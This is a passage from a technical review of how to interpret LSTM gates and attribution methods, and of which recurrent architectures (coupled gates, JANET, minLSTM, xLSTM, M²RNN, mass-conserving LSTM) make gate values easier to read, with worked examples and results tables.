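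Murdoch and colleagues were more interested in phrases than in single words. In "used to be my favorite", the other methods they tried scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, because the phrase is negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. To test this on more examples, they collected film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, with 1 meaning complete separation. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61 and leaving words out 0.58.

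They also compared word scores with the weights of a simple word-counting classifier. The correlation was 0.76 on the film reviews, the highest of five methods. On Yelp reviews it was 0.52, below the 0.56 of an older decomposition. Arras and her co-authors object that a word-counting model ignores context, so an accurate explanation of an LSTM should sometimes differ from it. The phrase labels have a similar weakness because they record how people read a phrase, not how the network used it.

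The most distinctive result is the interaction score, which Murdoch and colleagues calculated for negated phrases. It clearly separated positive ones, such as "isn't a bad film", from negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting". Scores calculated by leaving words out overlapped for the two kinds. A plot of gate values could not have shown this separation directly, because a gate value doesn't indicate whether sentiment is positive or negative.

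### Saliency that fades for early inputs

A saliency map shows the size of the gradient for every input at every step. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues found in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that these maps can be blank where the important inputs are. They made sequences of random noise, 100 steps long with 100 features, and marked the class by adding 1 to a block of features or subtracting 1 from it. They scored the overlap between the map and the input from 0 to 1.

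| Position of the block | LSTM accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 |

The middle row matters most. The block was the only information about the class, so a network with 98.6 per cent accuracy must have used it. The result for the early block is not evidence against the map, because the network was close to guessing and had probably not learned to use the block. Even the best of the modified networks had an overlap of only about 0.12, so the zeros matter less than the mismatch between overlap and accuracy.

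The cause is the same multiplication of derivatives that makes training signals vanish, with the gradient now running from the output to the inputs. In Ismail and colleagues' derivation, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by o_t * (1 - tanh²(c_t)) * f_t. This exaggerates the decay, because the direct path along the cell state passes through the output gate and the tanh only once. With f = 0.99, o = 0.5 and a cell state near zero, their factor leaves about 10^-31 of the gradient after 100 steps, whereas the direct path leaves 0.18. Saliency therefore doesn't have to fade in every LSTM.

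An input with a small gradient can also matter. Forty steps that each shift the output slightly in the same direction can together decide the class, while one noisy value near the end has a larger gradient but shifts the output in no consistent direction. This may be what happened with the middle block.

Brain scans gave similar results. Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs to identify which task a person was doing from scans that ended with a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet over 70 per cent of the top tenth of features in the LSTM's saliency map came from that period. Removing that top tenth cut accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the features ranked highest by a modified network, which had direct access to earlier inputs, cut the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent. The ordinary LSTM was therefore relying on inputs that its own map did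 not rank highly.

Relevance can also fade as it is propagated back to earlier inputs. Arras and her co-authors showed that, if candidates depend only on the current input, an old candidate's relevance shrinks at the same rate as its retention weight, so the fading is accurate in that case.

### State gradients: what the network retains from its inputs

Gradients can also describe memory without reference to any particular output. In *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq calculated how each number in the cell state depends on each number in an earlier word's embedding, the vector that represents the word to the network. For each delay between the word and the state, they averaged the resulting table over a text and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in the embedding that affect the state and how strongly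 each does so. This method doesn't require guessing in advance what the network remembers. They also rescaled the embeddings to have equal variance in all directions, since otherwise a property could look weak just because the embedding represents it with large numbers.

The first test of the method used sequences with a known memory requirement. A random symbol appeared once, another symbol repeated 15 times, a new random symbol appeared, and then the first symbol repeated 15 times. An LSTM with 50 cells learned this pattern almost perfectly. The influence of the first symbol fell initially, grew again as the time to predict it approached, and almost disappeared after 32 steps, when it was no longer needed. At the same point, a classifier trained on the cell state could no longer identify the symbol.

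In a 256-cell language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a word's influence was at first spread over many directions. After more than 40 words, about five of the 64 directions accounted for nearly all of the remaining influence. Nouns and verbs had the most influence, and determiners, prepositions and conjunctions the least. The timescale of a word's influence was about 1.5 words for "the" and about 9 for "congressional". The influence of rare words generally lasted longer, which agrees with Mahto and colleagues' finding that long-lived cells help most with rare words.

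However, averaging can hide a word's influence. If a word raises a cell's value in half its contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average influence is zero. The method also measures effects on the state, not on predictions. Verwimp and colleagues found that the difference between singular and plural nouns faded steadily, while Lakretz and colleagues' network kept grammatical number in two cells until the verb arrived. The findings may differ because the networks were different, but averaging over all nouns could also hide a memory that matters only in some sentences.

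### Explaining a quantum error decoder

In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) studied LSTMs that help correct errors in the Steane code, a quantum code that spreads one protected qubit over seven physical ones. Repeated measurements produce check bits, which reveal errors, and flag bits, which indicate that a single fault may have spread to two qubits. Two LSTM layers process these bits round by round, and further layers predict whether the protected qubit has flipped.

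Bödeker and colleagues used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it joins every possible subset of the other inputs. The time needed for the exact calculation doubles with each extra input, so DeepSHAP uses a modified backward pass instead. They applied it only to the input bits. They noted that it could also score neurons inside the network but left this out of their study, so their explanations did not use gate values.

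The scores still gave some insight into the decoder's logic. A single fault that can spread to two qubits leaves a particular pair of check and flag bits, and the scores for the two bits in these pairs were unusually strongly correlated. The gap in correlation between these pairs and others widened during training as the decoder learned to handle single faults. By about epoch 27 (the 27th pass through the training data), the decoder could correct all single faults.

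The researchers also used the scores to diagnose a weaker network that predicted two kinds of flip at once. The scores for its output on one kind showed correlations between bits that were informative only about the other. They concluded that the network was mixing up the two tasks. Separate networks for each kind of flip tolerated physical error rates about twice as high, which fits the diagnosis. The study doesn't test the diagnosis directly by changing the misleading bits and checking whether the wrong output changes.

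### Are attributions better than gate values?

Attributions usually explain a single prediction better than gate values do. A gate value has no sign and isn't tied to a particular output, whereas an attribution takes account of the candidates, the output weights and, in most methods, the information that passes through the hidden state. The best attribution methods have also passed tests that could have shown them to be wrong. None of these studies scored raw gate values on the same tests, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

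In the simplest cells, where the candidates and gates depend only on the current input, relevance propagation may have no advantage over a direct calculation from the saved gates and candidates. Both methods give each candidate its retention weight times its value, multiplied by a constant for the output.

Gate values can be more informative than relevance propagation about an input that acts by opening or closing a gate. In the small cell, the forget gate's fall to 0.119 shows when the reset happened, while relevance propagation assigns the reset no relevance. In a larger network, if an input gets almost no relevance but removing it changes the output a lot, it may have acted through a gate. Comparing the gate values recorded with and without that input will show which one.

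## Choosing a gate design that is easier to read

The methods so far all start from a trained network. Someone who can still choose the architecture could instead leave out the features that make a standard LSTM's gates hard to read. Its output gate hides the stored value, its input gate can add new values that obscure an old one while the forget gate stays open, and all its gates depend on the previous hidden state. Researchers have tried removing each of these features, mostly to save computation, so there is fairly good evidence about how the changes affect accuracy but much less about whether they make the gates easier to read.

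### Removing one part at a time

*LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) compared eight LSTM variants to a standard LSTM that had peephole connections. Each variant differed from the standard design in one respect. The three tasks were labelling every short slice of a recording with one of 61 speech sounds, turning pen movements into characters, and predicting the next step of chorales by Bach. For each design and dataset, the researchers trained 200 networks with random sizes, learning rates and other settings, then compared the 20 that did best on validation data. The 5,400 runs took almost 15 years of processor time.

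In the table, "worse" means a significantly worse average than the standard LSTM's, and a dash means no significant difference.

| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate (f = 1) | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh on the cell state (h = o * c) | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate (i = 1) | worse | worse | – |
| No output gate (o = 1) | worse | worse | – |
| No tanh on the candidate | worse | worse | – |
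| Coupled gates (f = 1 - i) | – | – | – |
| No peepholes | – | – | – |
| Gates also read the previous gate values | – | – | worse |

Fixing the forget gate at 1 would make an LSTM easier to read, since a candidate's retention weight would never change after the step when it was written. But it also makes cells hard to clear, as in the 1997 design, and it hurt performance on every task Greff and colleagues tested. They think the tanh applied to the cell state matters because the state can grow without limit and destabilise learning if it reaches the rest of the network without being squashed.

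Removing the output gate also makes an LSTM easier to read, because each hidden value then corresponds to only one cell state. Greff and colleagues found that removing this gate made no significant difference on music, and guessed that the same would be true for language modelling. Levy and colleagues' later results are roughly consistent with that guess, since dropping the output gate from their simplified language models hurt performance only slightly.

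A dash in the table is weak evidence that a part is useless, since a comparison of 20 networks can miss a small drop in accuracy. Removing a gate also removed its weights, so some of the damage may come from having fewer parameters. Greff and colleagues measured only accuracy, not whether the simpler networks were easier to understand.

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Bridging LSTM Architecture and the Neural Dynamics during Reading*, trained LSTMs with 50 cells on a Harry Potter novel, leaving out one chapter. They then used the networks' internal values on that chapter to predict brain scans of eight people reading it. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the cell state scored 0.86 and the hidden state 0.61. Removing the forget gates, by fixing them all at 1, seemed to improve the predictions, while fixing the output gates at 1 made them much worse.

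Qian and colleagues suggest that a network does not need to forget much within part of one chapter. A plain average of the vectors for all the words read so far also scored 0.82, so slowly accumulating summaries, like those a cell without a forget gate produces, may simply match the scans better. I would not drop the forget gate from a forecasting or language model on this evidence.

### Coupled gates turn the sum into an average

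Coupling the gates, by setting i = 1 - f, limits how far new values can bury an old one:

```
c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + (1 - f_t) * g_t
```

The forget gate is now the weight on the past, and whatever remains goes to the candidate. Over a whole sequence the weights add up to exactly 1, if the starting state has a share too. With forget gates of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three steps, they are

```
starting state:   0.2 * 0.9 * 0.5        =  0.09
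candidate 1:      (1 - 0.2) * 0.9 * 0.5  =  0.36
candidate 2:      (1 - 0.9) * 0.5        =  0.05
candidate 3:      1 - 0.5                =  0.50
```

In the earlier example of a cell that added 0.45 at each of 50 steps, the original value of 1.0 made up only 3 per cent of the final state. In a coupled cell, a forget gate of 0.99 means an input gate of 0.01. With the same candidates of 0.9, the state after 50 steps is 0.96, and 63 per cent of it comes from the original value. The state also stays between -1 and 1, where the tanh is not flat, so different stored values remain distinguishable to the rest of the network.

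Coupling removes the cell's ability to count, but it seems to reduce performance only slightly on ordinary tasks. Greff and colleagues' results suggest this, and *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* also reports that coupling made a negligible difference. The paper compares a coupled cell to a low-pass filter, which follows slow changes in a signal and smooths out fast ones.

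The same paper also shows how a small addition can spoil a gate plot. Gates near 1 are hard to train, so it adds a refine gate r, which adjusts the forget gate before the cell uses it:

```
effective gate = r * (1 - (1 - f)²) + (1 - r) * f²
```

When f is 0.9, the effective gate can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99, depending on r. Over 50 steps, the cell would keep less than 0.01 per cent of a value at 0.81 and 61 per cent at 0.99, but a plot of f would look the same in both cases. The effective gate is the better one to plot because it still has the simple meaning of a coupled gate.

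### Keeping only the forget gate

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby combined coupling with the removal of the output gate and the tanh on the cell state. In their network, JANET, the forget gate is the only gate left and the hidden state is the cell state itself:

```
f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fh c_(t-1) + b_f)
c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + (1 - f_t) * tanh(W_gx x_t + W_gh c_(t-1) + b_g)
h_t = c_t
```

JANET has half as many parameters as an LSTM with the same number of cells. It was nevertheless more accurate on all three classification tasks, averaged over ten runs:

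| Task | JANET | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), one pixel at a time | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| The same digits with shuffled pixels | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Four types of heartbeat | 89.4% | 87.4% |

Both networks used chrono initialisation, which may have favoured JANET on the digits. With ordinary biases, the LSTM failed outright in one of ten runs. Chrono initialisation prevented such failures but also lowered the best accuracy the LSTM reached. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby expected the LSTM to do better than JANET at predicting the next word, where every input matters and the network must produce an output at every step, but they did not test this.

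The version of JANET that worked best adds a larger fraction of the candidate than it erases of the old value. Its weight on the candidate is 1 - σ(s - 1), where s is the sum inside the forget gate's sigmoid. With s at 3, the cell keeps 95 per cent of its old value and adds 12 per cent of the candidate. The forget gate is still the fraction of the old value kept, but the two weights no longer add up to 1, so a state can reach about 2.7.

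JANET has no output gate, so a plot of its hidden state is a plot of its memory. Explaining why a forget gate closed is as hard as in a standard LSTM, because the gate still depends on every cell's previous value.

### Gates that depend only on the current input

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed that dependence too. In the version of their minLSTM with normalised gates, the equations are

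```
f_t  = σ(W_f x_t + b_f)
i_t  = σ(W_i x_t + b_i)
g_t  = W_g x_t + b_g
f'_t = f_t / (f_t + i_t)
i'_t = i_t / (f_t + i_t)
h_t  = f'_t * h_(t-1) + i'_t * g_t
```

The cell keeps a fraction f' of its old value, not f. If the raw forget and input gates are both 0.9, the cell keeps half its old value. If they are 0.09 and 0.01 respectively, it keeps 90 per cent.

In a one-layer minLSTM, each input has a fixed forget value and a fixed candidate for every cell, so for a model that reads characters, you could list them all in a table before running any text. Every retention weight is then a product of entries from the table. Replacing one character changes its contribution and rescales the contributions of everything before it, but doesn't affect the contributions of later characters.

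Feng and colleagues designed their model for speed rather than readability. Since no gate or candidate depends on the previous hidden state, a computer can process all the steps of a sequence in parallel. For sequences of 512 items, their model's training step was 235 times faster than an LSTM's when both used plain PyTorch code, although PyTorch's built-in LSTM is much better optimised than the one in this comparison.

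A minLSTM with one layer does poorly at selective copying, a task in which the network has to memorise the relevant symbols and ignore the fillers between them. It got 37.6 per cent right, compared with 85.7 per cent for two layers and 96.0 per cent for three. But from the second layer on, the inputs are outputs of the layer below, which already depend on the past. The gates in the added layers therefore depend on context again, and the simple table of gate values describes only the first layer.

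The minLSTM's test loss on the works of Shakespeare was 1.555, close to a transformer's 1.547. Feng and colleagues did not include an ordinary LSTM in their accuracy comparisons, so these figures don't show how simplifying the LSTM affects its accuracy.

Adding layers to a minLSTM doesn't give it every ability of an LSTM. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that recurrent models can't solve parity if their updates are linear in the old state and multiply it only by positive factors. The minLSTM update fits this description, so a minLSTM can't reliably track whether it is inside quotation marks in texts of arbitrary length. An LSTM can do this with a single cell.

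### xLSTM: when a forget gate of 1 forgets

The redesign in *xLSTM* (2024) gives cells a way to revise earlier decisions about what to store. It uses exponential gates, which have no upper limit, so a new item can outweigh everything already in the cell. The version that stores one number per cell works as follows, where s_i and s_f are the usual weighted sums for the two gates:

```
i_t = exp(s_i)
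f_t = σ(s_f) or exp(s_f)
c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t      cell state
n_t = f_t * n_(t-1) + i_t            normaliser
h_t = o_t * c_t / n_t                hidden state
```

The normaliser adds up the retention weights of all the candidates. Dividing by it, a step that *Distil-xLSTM* (2025) also sets out, turns the cell state into a weighted average. The fraction of the old average that survives a step is therefore

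```
f_t * n_(t-1) / n_t
```

This fraction depends on the input gate and on everything the cell has stored, as well as on the forget gate. There is a further complication because exponentials can become too large for the computer. The software keeps a running maximum m and works with rescaled gates:

```
m_t  = max(log f_t + m_(t-1), log i_t)
f'_t = exp(log f_t + m_(t-1) - m_t)
i'_t = exp(log i_t - m_t)
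```

The rescaling leaves c_t / n_t unchanged, but it means a recorded "forget gate" could be either f or f'. Suppose a cell's forget gate is 1 throughout and the sums for its input gate are 0, 0 and 5.

| Step | Input gate | Forget gate | Rescaled forget gate | Fraction of the old average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 148 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

At step 3 the cell discards almost 99 per cent of its old average even though its forget gate is fully open. Neither version of the gate gives the correct fraction of the old average kept at either step. Anyone plotting an xLSTM should also save the normaliser and plot that fraction, which has the same meaning as a coupled forget gate.

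The second kind of xLSTM cell stores a matrix. According to *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025), it adds a product of two vectors, a key and a value, at each step:

```
C_t = f_t * C_(t-1) + i_t * k_t v_tᵀ
n_t = f_t * n_(t-1) + i_t * k_t
```

The network reads this memory with a third vector, a query. It retrieves more of an old item when the query matches that item's key more closely, so the gates alone no longer determine how much weight each item gets.

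### A forget gate in a 2026 language model

M²RNN is a recurrent layer for language models that also stores a matrix, H, in each head. Its gates are coupled and depend only on the layer's current input, but its candidate still depends on the old state:

```
Z_t = tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_tᵀ)
H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 - f_t) Z_t
```

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the forget gate was still useful in a network with a much larger memory. They trained models with about 410 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the gate, and with memory stored as a vector of 1,360 numbers or as matrices holding 86,016. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

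| | No forget gate | Forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| Vector memory | 33.45 | 26.95 |
| Matrix memory | 26.41 | 22.97 |

Adding the gate to the model with the small memory helped almost as much as making the memory 63 times larger, and adding it to the model with the large memory still cut perplexity by 13 per cent. There is only one figure for each model, but the differences are large and agree with what Greff and colleagues found on much smaller networks.

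f_t is the exact share of the old matrix that passes directly to the next step. The head can remember more than that share, because the candidate also contains the old matrix. Mishra and colleagues start training with W equal to the identity matrix, which leaves each stored number in its place. With that W and no new input, a head whose forget gate stayed at 0 for ten steps would reduce a stored 0.5 only to 0.30.

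This feedback can help a network keep track of changes. In one test, networks trained on sequences of 128 steps had to track the order of three objects as they were repeatedly rearranged. M²RNN and an ordinary GRU were at least 99.5 per cent accurate up to 512 steps. A version of Gated DeltaNet, whose update is linear in the old state, didn't learn the task at all. But the feedback also makes training slow, because the steps have to run in order. Mishra and colleagues recommend using only a few such layers, and found that replacing a single layer of a hybrid model brought most of the benefit.

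### Gates that move a measurable quantity

The designs so far make it clearer how much a cell keeps, but not what it keeps. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, built a network for cases where the stored thing has a name, such as water, vehicles or energy. Their mass-conserving LSTM separates this quantity, x, from the other inputs, which only control the gates:

```
total_t = R_t c_(t-1) + i_t x_t
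c_t     = (1 - o_t) * total_t      stays in the cells
h_t     = o_t * total_t            leaves the network
```

The input gates of all the cells add up to 1, so they divide the incoming quantity among the cells. The table R moves stored amounts between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so the total doesn't change in the move. The output gate is the fraction of the stored amount that leaves. Hoedt and colleagues proved that the total in the cells always equals the starting amount plus everything that has come in, minus everything that has gone out.

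Suppose two cells hold 10 and 4 millimetres of water, and 6 millimetres of rain falls. The input gates split the rain equally between the cells. R moves a fifth of the first cell's contents to the second, and the output gates are 0 and 0.3.

```
after moving:     8     and  6
after rain:       11    and  9
leaves as flow:   0     and  2.7
stays:            11    and  6.3
```

The network started with 14 millimetres and received 6. It now holds 17.3 and has released 2.7, which again makes 20.

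Hoedt and colleagues trained ten mass-conserving networks on ten years of data from 447 river basins and combined their forecasts. The median score was 0.744, where 1 is perfect, against 0.763 for ordinary LSTMs and 0.676 for the best conventional model that conserves water. The mass-conserving networks underestimated the highest flows by 14.7 per cent, slightly less than the LSTMs' 15.7 per cent. They also generalised better on arithmetic. After learning to add two marked numbers in a list of 100, the mass-conserving design had a mean squared error of 0.009 on lists of 1,000, against 0.727 for the LSTM.

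To check what the cells stored, the researchers added up the values of four cells in one basin and compared the total with the water held as snow, using estimates from an established snow model rather than measurements. The correlation was about 0.9, although the network had never received any snow data. However, ordinary LSTMs also develop cells that track snow. The main advantage of this design is that its cells hold amounts in millimetres, and the correlation doesn't test this because it would be just as high if the four cells held twice as much water as they should.

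A better check would choose the cells on separate data, then compare those amounts with snow measured on the ground in many basins. Hoedt and colleagues suggest using measurements of soil moisture or groundwater during training to tie a particular cell to a particular store. Much of the rain in a real basin evaporates, and the network can learn to collect this water in a cell that never empties. The total across all the cells therefore need not equal the water in the basin.

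### Comparing the designs

"None reported" in the last column means that the papers discussed here report no test of whether people can read the design more easily.

| Design | What a gate value means | What it costs | Test of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without output gate | Same as in an LSTM, but the hidden value reveals the stored one | Worse on speech and handwriting | None reported |
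| Coupled gates | f is the weight on the past, 1 - f the weight on the candidate | No significant loss in three tasks; can't count | None reported |
| JANET | f is the fraction kept, and the stored value is visible | More accurate in three tasks; can't count; probably worse at next-word prediction | None reported |
| minLSTM | f' is the fraction kept; in the first layer, the current input alone sets it | 37.6% on selective copying with one layer; can't solve parity | None reported |
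| xLSTM, one number per cell | No fixed fraction without the normaliser | Harder to read from raw gates | Not a goal of the design |
| M²RNN | f is the share of a head's matrix that passes on directly | Slow to train | None reported |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Shares of a real quantity entering, moving and leaving | 0.744 against 0.763 on rivers; needs a conserved quantity | One comparison with modelled snow |

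Coupled gates look like the best default for someone who wants to read the gates later, unless the task involves counting. Training a standard LSTM on the same data is worthwhile, to see how much coupling the gates hurts performance. The mass-conserving design is the strongest choice where it applies, because its stored values can be checked against measurements. A one-layer minLSTM is the easiest to trace, but it only suits tasks simple enough for one layer to solve.

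The size of the memory limits how much the network can remember, whichever gates it uses. Zhou (2026) proved in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* that a model with a fixed-size state can reliably recall only a limited number of facts, however long the sequence. A JANET with 1,024 cells in 32-bit arithmetic carries 32,768 bits from step to step. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the network could hold at most about 2,100 arbitrary words, even if it used every bit.

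To test whether a simpler design is easier to read, researchers could train it and a standard LSTM on a task with a known memory requirement, such as the addition and subtraction tasks that Arras and colleagues used. For each network, they would predict from the gate values alone which earlier inputs affect the answer, then change those inputs and count how often the predictions were right.
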